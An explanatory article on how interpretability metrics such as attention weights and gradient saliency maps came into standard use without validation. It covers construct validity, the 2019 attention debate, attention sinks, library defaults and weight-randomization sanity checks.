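# How Untested Metrics Become Standard in Interpretability Research and Tools

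## What is an interpretability metric, and when is it valid?

Interpretability research is the study of how neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI systems, arrive at their outputs. A training procedure, not a programmer, shapes the working parts of a network, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the parts do. To do this, they use interpretability metrics, which are numbers computed from a model and used as evidence about how the model works or how good an explanation of it is. A metric might measure how much a word contributed to an answer, or how closely a short description fits a neuron.

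A metric may not measure the property it is named after, and researchers checked several well-known metrics only after they had entered software libraries and published comparisons. A metric is ad hoc if people adopt it because it is convenient, without prior evidence that it measures what they say it measures, though some ad hoc metrics later pass their tests.

### Weights, activations, neurons and gradients

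A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers that multiply and add. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or lists of numbers that stand for the words of a sentence. The outputs might be probabilities for each possible next word. The multipliers are called weights. Training adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors, and they stay fixed afterward. The intermediate results are called activations, and they depend on the input. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

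A gradient is a rate of change. If increasing one input number by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the gradient of the output with respect to that input is 3. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while interpretability researchers often use gradients with respect to the input. Computing these takes very little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel or word at once.

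Single neurons are awkward to study because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss this property, commonly known as polysemanticity, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They hope each item, usually called a feature, stands for one recognizable concept.

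### Turning a property into a number

Researchers can't directly measure importance, meaning or understanding in a network, so they have to pick something measurable to stand for them. This choice is the operationalization. Social scientists have long dealt with the same problem. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give the example of socioeconomic status, which can't be observed directly and which analysts often replace with income. Income is a passable measure for a chief executive or a barista, but not for an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

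A worse case from the same paper involves American healthcare programs that offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs. Many of the models that select those patients use the cost of care to measure need. But patients with poor access to care have lower costs at the same level of illness, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed, only 18% of the patients selected for the program were Black. Even a correct calculation would give the wrong result, because the error is in using cost to measure need.

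When a model labels a film review negative, we might want to know which word was most important. One operationalization of importance is the size of the gradient at each word, and another is the drop in the model's score when someone deletes the word. These can disagree completely. For example, suppose the output equals an input x when x is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 when x is larger. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, because a small change in x doesn't change the output, but setting x to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. Both results are calculated correctly, and they differ because "importance" is loose enough to cover both measures.

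In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the background concept (everything people might mean by "importance") from the systematized concept (one explicit definition), the instrument (the code or procedure) and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Their examples are benchmarks for stereotyping and mathematical reasoning, but the argument applies fairly directly to interpretability too. Nobody can show that an importance score is mistaken unless someone has first defined "important", for example as "the output would change without it".

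### Validity, reliability, faithfulness, plausibility

A metric is valid to the degree that it measures the property people claim it measures. It is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when arbitrary choices change, such as the random sample. Jacobs and Wallach borrow the question "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

Their example of poor reliability is a New York City teacher with 26 years of experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that much in a year. A measure can also be reliable but wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning. Similarly, computing a gradient twice on the same network and input gives the same answer apart from rounding, but that agreement doesn't show whether the gradient tracks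 importance. Reliability is also a problem for SAEs, whose failure modes, according to Barez and colleagues, include instability across random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run).

More stability is not always better. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which introduced much of this thinking to psychology, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out that whether stable scores are desirable depends on the theory of the thing measured. An attribution map, for example, scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A map that came out the same for every model would be perfectly stable but worthless.

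An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the model's computation, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Suppose the film-review model bases its prediction on the string "2/10" at the end of the text. A map that highlights "dull" and "lifeless" is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights "2/10" is faithful.

Testing whether explanations help people does not establish that they are faithful, because an explanation can be useful without reflecting how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the explanations that look better, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights reflect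 nothing of how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using human ratings to test faithfulness, because people who could already recognize the true explanation would not need the method.

They also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where the two disagree. It is more useful to find out how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Jacobs and Wallach likewise describe validity as always a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues insist that evidence for an instrument's validity in one context does not carry over to the next, and that users have to examine validity again each time.

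### Metrics that explain and metrics that grade

Some metrics produce an explanation, such as an attribution map or a rule that a neuron "represents" whatever is present when its activation exceeds a threshold. Other metrics grade an existing explanation. For the autointerpretability score, a language model reads a text description of a neuron or an SAE feature and predicts when that unit will be active, and the score measures how good the predictions are. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists several more grading metrics, including fidelity (whether a simplified model's predictions match the original's), stability across similar examples, and compactness. He adds that doing well on these metrics does not always make an explanation correct or useful.

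The distinction matters because researchers usually defend a metric that explains by pointing to a metric that grades. If the grading metric is invalid, so are the defense and every ranking of methods that used it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which proposes standard documentation for metrics in explainable AI (XAI), reports that such metrics are rarely validated outside the setting in which their developers introduced them. It proposes that developers describe how a method could score highly without any improvement in the property the metric is meant to measure.

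Two explanations can also score equally well when only one is right. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a toy dataset in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. On this dataset, "doctor" and "male" describe equally well a neuron that makes the model choose a masculine Spanish word. Any metric computed on the dataset must give the two descriptions the same score, although only one implies that the model is biased. Telling them apart requires sentences about female doctors or males who are not doctors.

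### Evidence when nobody knows the true explanation

The ideal test of a metric would compare its output with the correct answer, but for a real network the correct answer is generally unknown. Psychologists had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing whether a measure relates to other measures and behavior as theory predicts. They describe a hypothetical test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That result alone could mean that X measures anxiety or that it measures academic ambition. But if X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, the ambition interpretation looks weak. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that generates such predictions a nomological network, and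 they argue that without one there is nothing to validate a measure against.

Sometimes the web lets us roughly estimate how much of a test's variation is relevant to what it is meant to measure. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which creativity by definition excludes, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, about 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. The relevant share is then somewhere between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but much more informative than calling the test "validated".

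Philosophers still disagree about what makes a measurement valid. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid if the property it measures exists and differences in that property cause differences in the measurements. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds this too demanding for abilities like reasoning in language models. He sides with Cronbach and Meehl, who tie validity to a network of relations linking the property to observations and to other properties. Interpretability metrics can arguably meet Borsboom's causal standard more easily than ability tests can. Many of them target a causal fact, such as whether the output would change if a certain activation did, and a researcher can set that activation and run the model again, whereas a psychologist cannot set a person's anxiety and repeat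 the test. Claims that a neuron "represents" something are less precise and still need the network of relations.

Researchers can get this evidence in a few ways. One is to construct data and models under constraints that determine the correct explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) takes this approach, which has the advantage of needing no human judgments about which explanation is right. Another is to run a randomized baseline, which repeats the analysis after replacing the relevant learned parts of the system with random values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that attribution, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks.

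Agreement with interventions is more direct. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component S on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(model run on x) − M(model run on x with S's activations replaced),

where M is some score for the behavior under study, such as the probability of the right answer. They then correlate these effects with the importance scores that a metric assigned. A high correlation is evidence that the scores track causal influence. The result does depend on what goes in as the replacement, which might be zeros, an average or noise, so the yardstick has an operationalization of its own.

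The last source is success at predicting something new. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviors of language models and tested their causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. They then gave a second AI model the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. In some runs, this predictor could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations, including SAEs. None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of predictor.

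The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier studies of models trained to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that an implanted quirk stands out in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behavior is an ordinary part of the prompt. If so, success on implanted quirks can overstate how well a tool will work on natural behaviors. Their own test covers only causes that a prompt edit can expose, and some of the outcomes may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

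Agreement between two metrics is weaker evidence of their validity than it may seem, because both can share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that different scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending would probably agree, since many are based on arrests rather than crimes. Two attribution methods that both start from gradients could likewise agree because of a shared flaw.

### Entrenchment

Metrics can stay in use for reasons unrelated to this evidence. Wallach and colleagues report hearing people defend current evaluations of generative AI on the grounds that they "kind of work and everyone uses them". Psychology has had decades longer to validate its measures, yet Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular ones is unknown because few researchers carried out the program that Cronbach and Meehl set out.

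A metric is entrenched when it stays in use because tools, papers and habits depend on it, whatever the evidence for its validity. Critics could call any popular metric entrenched, so the term should apply only if the metric's use outlasts evidence against it or never depended on evidence. A metric was not entrenched if researchers adopted it because it had passed a relevant test, or dropped it once it had failed one, even if many libraries included it.

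A metric that became standard because it was convenient may still prove to measure what its users hoped when someone tests it. A failed test counts only against the use that was tested. Even if gradients turned out to be a poor guide to which words a model relied on, an engineer could still reasonably use them to find inputs where a tiny change flips the output, because gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes.

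## Do attention weights show which inputs a model used?

Attention is the part of a modern language model that moves information between words. It computes fractions called attention weights, which researchers have often read as a measure of how important each input was. Papers had presented these weights as explanations since at least 2015, but when Jain and Wallace tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), they knew of no earlier formal evaluation.

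### How attention works

Present-day language models are mostly transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head multiplies each token's vector by three sets of learned weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j:

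s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and d is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Finally, the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

If two tokens have scores of 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Despite their name, attention weights are activations, not learned weights.

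Softmax makes the attention weights in each row positive and makes them sum to one for any input, so they look like a division of credit even when no token is relevant. A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, which the model multiplies by the weight. Suppose our two tokens, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, have value vectors of lengths (norms) 0.1 and 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, more than five times as long despite having a ninth of the weight.

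Kobayashi and colleagues turned this point into a metric in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They multiply each attention weight by the norm of the vector it applies to, measured after the head's output transformation. Earlier studies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, had found that some heads put much of their weight on the markers that separate sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues found that those markers contribute little because their vectors are small.

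Norms still don't fully measure importance. Two long vectors can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a large contribution may have little effect on later layers. A transformer also adds each token's previous vector back in after every attention step, which carries forward a good deal of information that attention weights don't measure.

### From alignment plots to a library setting

Attention weights were first used in language research for translation. In 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published a translation network with an attention layer and plotted its weights on a grid of English words against French words. The largest weights mostly followed the diagonal, and they reversed direction where French reverses the word order, as in "European Economic Area" and "zone économique européenne". Anyone who knows both languages can check such a plot, because word alignment has a more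 or less correct answer.

Researchers then used the same picture for tasks such as classifying film reviews. They now read the weights as showing which words caused the prediction, and a bilingual reader could no longer check them. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues for the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models." They add that one of them had also presented attention as a source of interpretability.

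The transformer made pictures of attention weights harder to read. The large version of BERT, for example, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 grids of weights for every input. In 2017, Llion Jones released a visualizer that overlays the heads of one layer. Jesse Vig extended it into BertViz, a free tool with separate views for single heads, the whole model, and the query and key entries behind a weight.

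Within a few months, Vig became more careful about what the visualizations mean. In April 2019, Vig wrote in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) that attention can help interpret a model's decisions, and left measuring how attention affects predictions to future work. By June, Vig had added in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) that attention's value for explaining individual predictions may be limited, citing Jain and Wallace. The current documentation, on the *BertViz* page of PyPI (the public index of Python software), has a section headed "Attention as 'explanation'?". It states that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions directly, and refers users to attribution-map tools if they want to know how the input influenced the output.

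BertViz's users had been warned, but the software still made attention weights the easiest thing to look at. In Hugging Face's model library, a user can get every attention weight by adding the setting output_attentions=True, which is off by default, when loading a model. The queries and keys are harder to get, so BertViz shows them only for three models whose code Vig modified. None of its views displays the value vectors, which Vig listed as future work in both papers.

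Other visualizers appeared after the 2019 criticism. *Dodrio* (2021) compares attention weights with a sentence's grammatical structure. AttViz (Robnik-Šikonja, Luz, Pollak and colleagues, 2021) displays links between tokens to help with "explanation and debugging". By May 2026, BertViz had 8,073 stars on GitHub, according to Gitpedia's *Bertviz* page.

### The 2019 debate

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, which were standard text models before transformers. A BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of those vectors.

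The study compared rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes. With leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Noise from the many irrelevant words in a text could explain some of the weakness of these correlations. But the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average.

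The most informative result is probably that the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. They suspect that a BiLSTM's vector for a word already contains information from the whole text, so a large weight at the position of "waste" doesn't necessarily fall on the word itself. Transformers mix information between positions in every layer, so the same worry applies to them.

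For the second property, they kept the trained model and swapped in other attention weights. In one example, the model gave a negative film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is fully negative, and the weights favored the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006, and a deliberate search found weights that favored "was" and still gave 0.01. Heatmaps of the two sets of weights would give clear but contradictory explanations of the same prediction. In the other datasets too, the search often found weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. Changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words almost determine the answer.

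In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith also intervened on trained text classifiers, setting selected attention weights to zero and checking whether the decision changed. Larger weights tended to affect the decision more, but rankings based on gradients were often better than rankings based on attention at predicting the effect of a removal. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and by no means a fail-safe one.

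Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the network, so weights that a researcher substitutes for one text at a time do not belong to any trained model. Substitute weights are also easy to find, because a typical film review in the data has 179 tokens, which gives the search 179 weights to adjust while keeping only one output constant. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

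They proposed four tests of their own, on BiLSTM classifiers:

1. **Uniform weights.** They trained models with equal attention on every word. On two news datasets, the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. These models barely needed attention, so shuffling it could hardly have mattered. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
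2. **Random seeds.** They retrained the model with eight different seeds to see how much attention weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences the weights were quite stable. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the adversarial weights there less surprising.
3. **Weights as guides.** They gave the attention weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation, and measured how well it could then classify.
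4. **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible.

The second test can weaken the case made by defenders of attention. If two equally good training runs give different heatmaps for the same patient, the heatmap is unreliable regardless of what the adversary can do.

The fourth test succeeded in part. On long film reviews, the adversary reached an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, with attention weights at an average distance of 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. Attention weights are thus easy to manipulate even under fair rules, though Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that the one-text-at-a-time search had exaggerated how easy it is. The third test produced the best evidence in favor of attention:

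| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights were better guides than equal weights on all four datasets, and much better than the adversary's on three. They clearly hold information about which words are useful for the task. But a different network did the classifying, so this doesn't establish that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words when it made a particular prediction.

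The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that the adversarial models should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth and that nobody knows how strong a correlation to expect.

### Should attention agree with other metrics at all?

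Later researchers tested attention by its agreement with attribution methods and presented higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether the attribution methods agree with one another. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. They used 500 examples from each of five datasets and three training runs per model. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so one would expect those pairs to agree. The table gives the range of mean Kendall's τ over datasets and pairs of methods.

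| Comparison | BiLSTM, film reviews | DistilBERT, all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and an attribution method | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Two attribution methods built separately | 0.44 to 0.87 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Two attribution methods, one built on the other | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

Jain and Wallace's argument holds up well for a BiLSTM on film reviews, where the attribution methods largely agree with each other but not with attention. On the transformer, low agreement is little evidence about attention in particular, because the methods used to evaluate it disagree with each other just as much. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, correlated at no more than 0.18.

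Part of the disagreement may come from Kendall's τ, which counts the order of the unimportant words as much as the order of the important ones. In one example from Neely and colleagues, nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically" and the heatmaps look alike, yet the average correlation is 0.01. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this problem, but it requires choosing how many to compare, and other researchers have found widespread disagreement that way too.

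Neely and colleagues recommend that the field stop using agreement as a test, which seems right for transformers. Their suggested replacement, having people judge whether explanations fit human intuition for the use at hand, is less convincing because it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Interventions on the model, like those Serrano and Smith made, test more directly which inputs it used.

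### Attention sinks

Treating attention weights as importance has a more basic problem in large language models, where much of the weight falls on tokens with almost no meaning. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these tokens attention sinks in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. If these weights measured importance, the first token would be the most important input in almost every case. Sinks also appear at BERT's sentence markers and at plain background patches in image models.

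Hiding the first token from a heatmap doesn't solve this. If the first token holds 0.95 of the attention weight and another token holds 0.03, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 makes the other token look responsible for 60% of the result.

In the April 2019 BertViz paper, Vig noticed that many heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, put all their weight on the first token, apparently when the text lacked the feature they usually respond to. According to Su and colleagues, a common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere.

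*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces a more specific cause in Llama-2-7B. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token receives an average of several value vectors. Averages vary less than single vectors, so the first token stands out. Particular neurons in an early layer then amplify the difference until later queries match the first token's key almost regardless of the text.

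They tested this by intervening. When they stopped the token at position 10 from reading anything before it, that token became a sink. Increasing the variance of its vector had the same effect, but lengthening the vector by the same factor did not. Models they trained without the sum-to-one rule had much weaker sinks. This last result fits both explanations, because dropping the rule removes both the leftover weight and the averaging. Under either explanation, a token's meaning has little effect on whether it becomes a sink, and sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens.

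Measuring sinks also involves an arbitrary choice. Under one criterion that Su and colleagues describe, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than some large multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. Because each row of attention weights sums to one, the average total is one, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, a text of 900 tokens therefore can't contain a sink.

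### Attention explanations after 2019

Researchers continued to use attention weights to explain models after the criticism. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 studies from January 2020 to January 2024 that explain attention-based models, most of which combine several types of input, such as images and text. Three of the studies present interfaces. Of the other 52, the review classifies 18 (34.6%) as attention-based methods, the largest category. The rest combine attention with gradients or similar signals (8), mix separate methods (6), train the model to explain itself in words (6), use models with some interpretability built in (6), rely on gradients alone (3), probe or remove components (3), or use methods that work for any model (2).

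The figure of 18 only roughly measures how many papers displayed attention weights. Two of the 18 analyzed other layers instead, and at least six papers under other headings showed attention maps alongside something else. The reviewers also selected for attention-based models, so the share can't be generalized to interpretability research as a whole.

One study in the review, which predicted depression from health records, displayed the last layer's weights in BertViz without specifying how it combined the heads. Another explained diagnosis codes by "top attention scores" without specifying how it calculated them, and was the only study in the review that did not evaluate its explanations. Kibria and colleagues counted 81 evaluations of explanations across the 52 studies. Of these, 47 were qualitative, and often compared a few examples with intuition or domain knowledge. No study randomized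 its model's parameters to check whether its explanations changed.

*Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026) reviews 191 studies from 2016 to 2025 and reports conflicting views on whether attention weights give faithful explanations. It sorts the work into studies that visualize attention, studies that probe it for linguistic knowledge, and studies that intervene on the model to find out what attention does, and only the intervention studies test causes directly.

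### What attention weights can show

Attention weights exactly record one step in the computation, the proportions in which a head mixed the value vectors at a given layer. If a weight is zero, the head took nothing from that position, although the same information may have arrived through another head or an earlier layer.

Attention weights are enough to describe what kind of pattern a head follows. In the June 2019 paper, Vig shows one GPT-2 head in which each word's weight goes to the word before it, and another in which the weight fades with distance and hardly depends on the text. These claims are about the weights themselves, so the weights are valid evidence for them. The weights can also show that a head correlates with a grammatical relation, but that correlation doesn't show that the model needs the head to handle grammar.

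Researchers can also use attention weights to form hypotheses. Vig gave GPT-2 a sentence in which a doctor asks a nurse a question, followed by "She" or "He". One head attended strongly from "She" to "nurse" and more from "He" to "doctor", which matched the text the model then generated. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the head contributes to gender bias. To show that it does, a researcher would have to change or disable the head and see whether the model's text changes.

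For word alignment, the original use, researchers can check the output against alignments made by hand. Kobayashi and colleagues recovered reasonable alignments from a transformer by including the norms, and Kibria and colleagues describe a later method, ALTI+, whose developers checked its alignments against human ones. Jain and Wallace's own numbers suggest that the weights are a fairly good guide to importance in models that process each word separately before attention.

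## Do gradient maps depend on what the network learned?

Critics of attention weights often compared them with gradients, but nobody had tested gradients much either. A gradient map is an attribution map made from the gradient at each pixel or word. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) says that researchers compared the early variants by how clear the maps looked. The 2017 paper that introduced one variant, SmoothGrad, says that there was no ground truth for a quantitative evaluation.

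In 2018, a group at Google Brain tested these methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and drawing the maps again. Some of the clearest maps hardly changed.

### Five kinds of gradient map

Let S(x) be the network's score for one class, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed in 2013, is simply

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

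For images it usually looks like scattered noise with a vague shape in it. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the input value at the same position (⊙ means entry by entry):

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

Integrated gradients, from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the real input:

E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

These scores always add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

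Guided backpropagation, from 2014, changes the backward pass. The function that turns a neuron's negative values into zero is called ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also drops the gradient whenever it is negative:

R_l = 1[f_l > 0] · 1[R_(l+1) > 0] · R_(l+1)

Here f_l is the unit's activation, R_(l+1) is the signal arriving from the layer above, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are sharp, but they are generally not the gradient of the network's output.

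Grad-CAM, from 2016, uses the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each filter k produces a grid of activations A^k. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid's Z positions and uses the averages as weights:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij,  E = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The result is a coarse map, which users enlarge to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

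A small function shows how much these choices matter. Let

f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 0.1·x₂

The sum of the first two terms rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At (2, 1), the output is 1.1, of which x₁ contributes 1.0.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
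| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0.1 |

The gradient gives x₁ a score of zero, as in the earlier example of a flat function. Integrated gradients gives it a nonzero score, but only if the baseline lies before the flat part. Guided backpropagation seems to do well, but only because it discards the negative signal from the second ReLU. If we double that term, so that f = ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 0.1·x₂, increasing x₁ at this point lowers the output, yet guided backpropagation still gives x₁ a score of +1.

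### Library defaults

Two libraries made these methods easy to run. iNNvestigate, for Keras, appeared in August 2018 with the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, but without Grad-CAM. Facebook released Captum, for PyTorch, in October 2019, and it now includes all five methods.

Captum and iNNvestigate have different defaults, which a user can easily miss. Captum's plain gradient method returns absolute values unless the user turns this off, while iNNvestigate's keeps the signs. Captum's Grad-CAM skips the final ReLU by default, so its maps can contain negative scores. For integrated gradients, both libraries use a baseline of zero unless the user supplies another. Zero is black for raw pixel values, but gray if the user has first subtracted the average color, as is common.

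For text, researchers must also choose how to turn each word's gradient into one number, because each word enters the network as a vector (its embedding) and its gradient is therefore a vector too. Two standard ways are to take the gradient's length or its dot product with the embedding, and either may be reported as "the gradient". Suppose word A has embedding (2, 0) and gradient (0, 3), and word B has embedding (1, 1) and gradient (1, 1). A looks more important by length (3 against about 1.4), but B looks more important by dot product (2 against 0).

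### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described the Google Brain test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first part, they replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, then those of the layer below as well, and so on down to the input. They also randomized individual layers while leaving the others unchanged. Their main network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomized in 17 stages. They repeated the test on smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

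In the second part, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot depend much on the relation between images and labels.

They measured similarity in several ways:

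- **Spearman rank correlation** compares the order of the pixels' scores. They computed it both with the signs and after taking absolute values.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares brightness and pattern patch by patch.
- **HOG similarity** correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

As a calibration, they compared real gradient maps with random noise, and every measure came out within 0.002 of zero.

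The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed nearly the same after the upper layers were randomized. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands, and its guided backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from the one produced when all its weights were random. The map showed the outline of the bones, so it would not have helped anyone check the network's medical reasoning.

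For integrated gradients and gradient times input, some measures fell sharply, but the pictures still looked like the input. This is largely because both methods multiply by the input, and a picture of a digit multiplied by random numbers still looks like a speckled digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to edge detectors, image-processing programs that outline objects without any training. They also show how a network can act as an edge detector. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Near an edge, the units' states differ, so the gradient differs from its surroundings, even if the filter is random.

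### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

A few months before the test appeared, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a random network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer.

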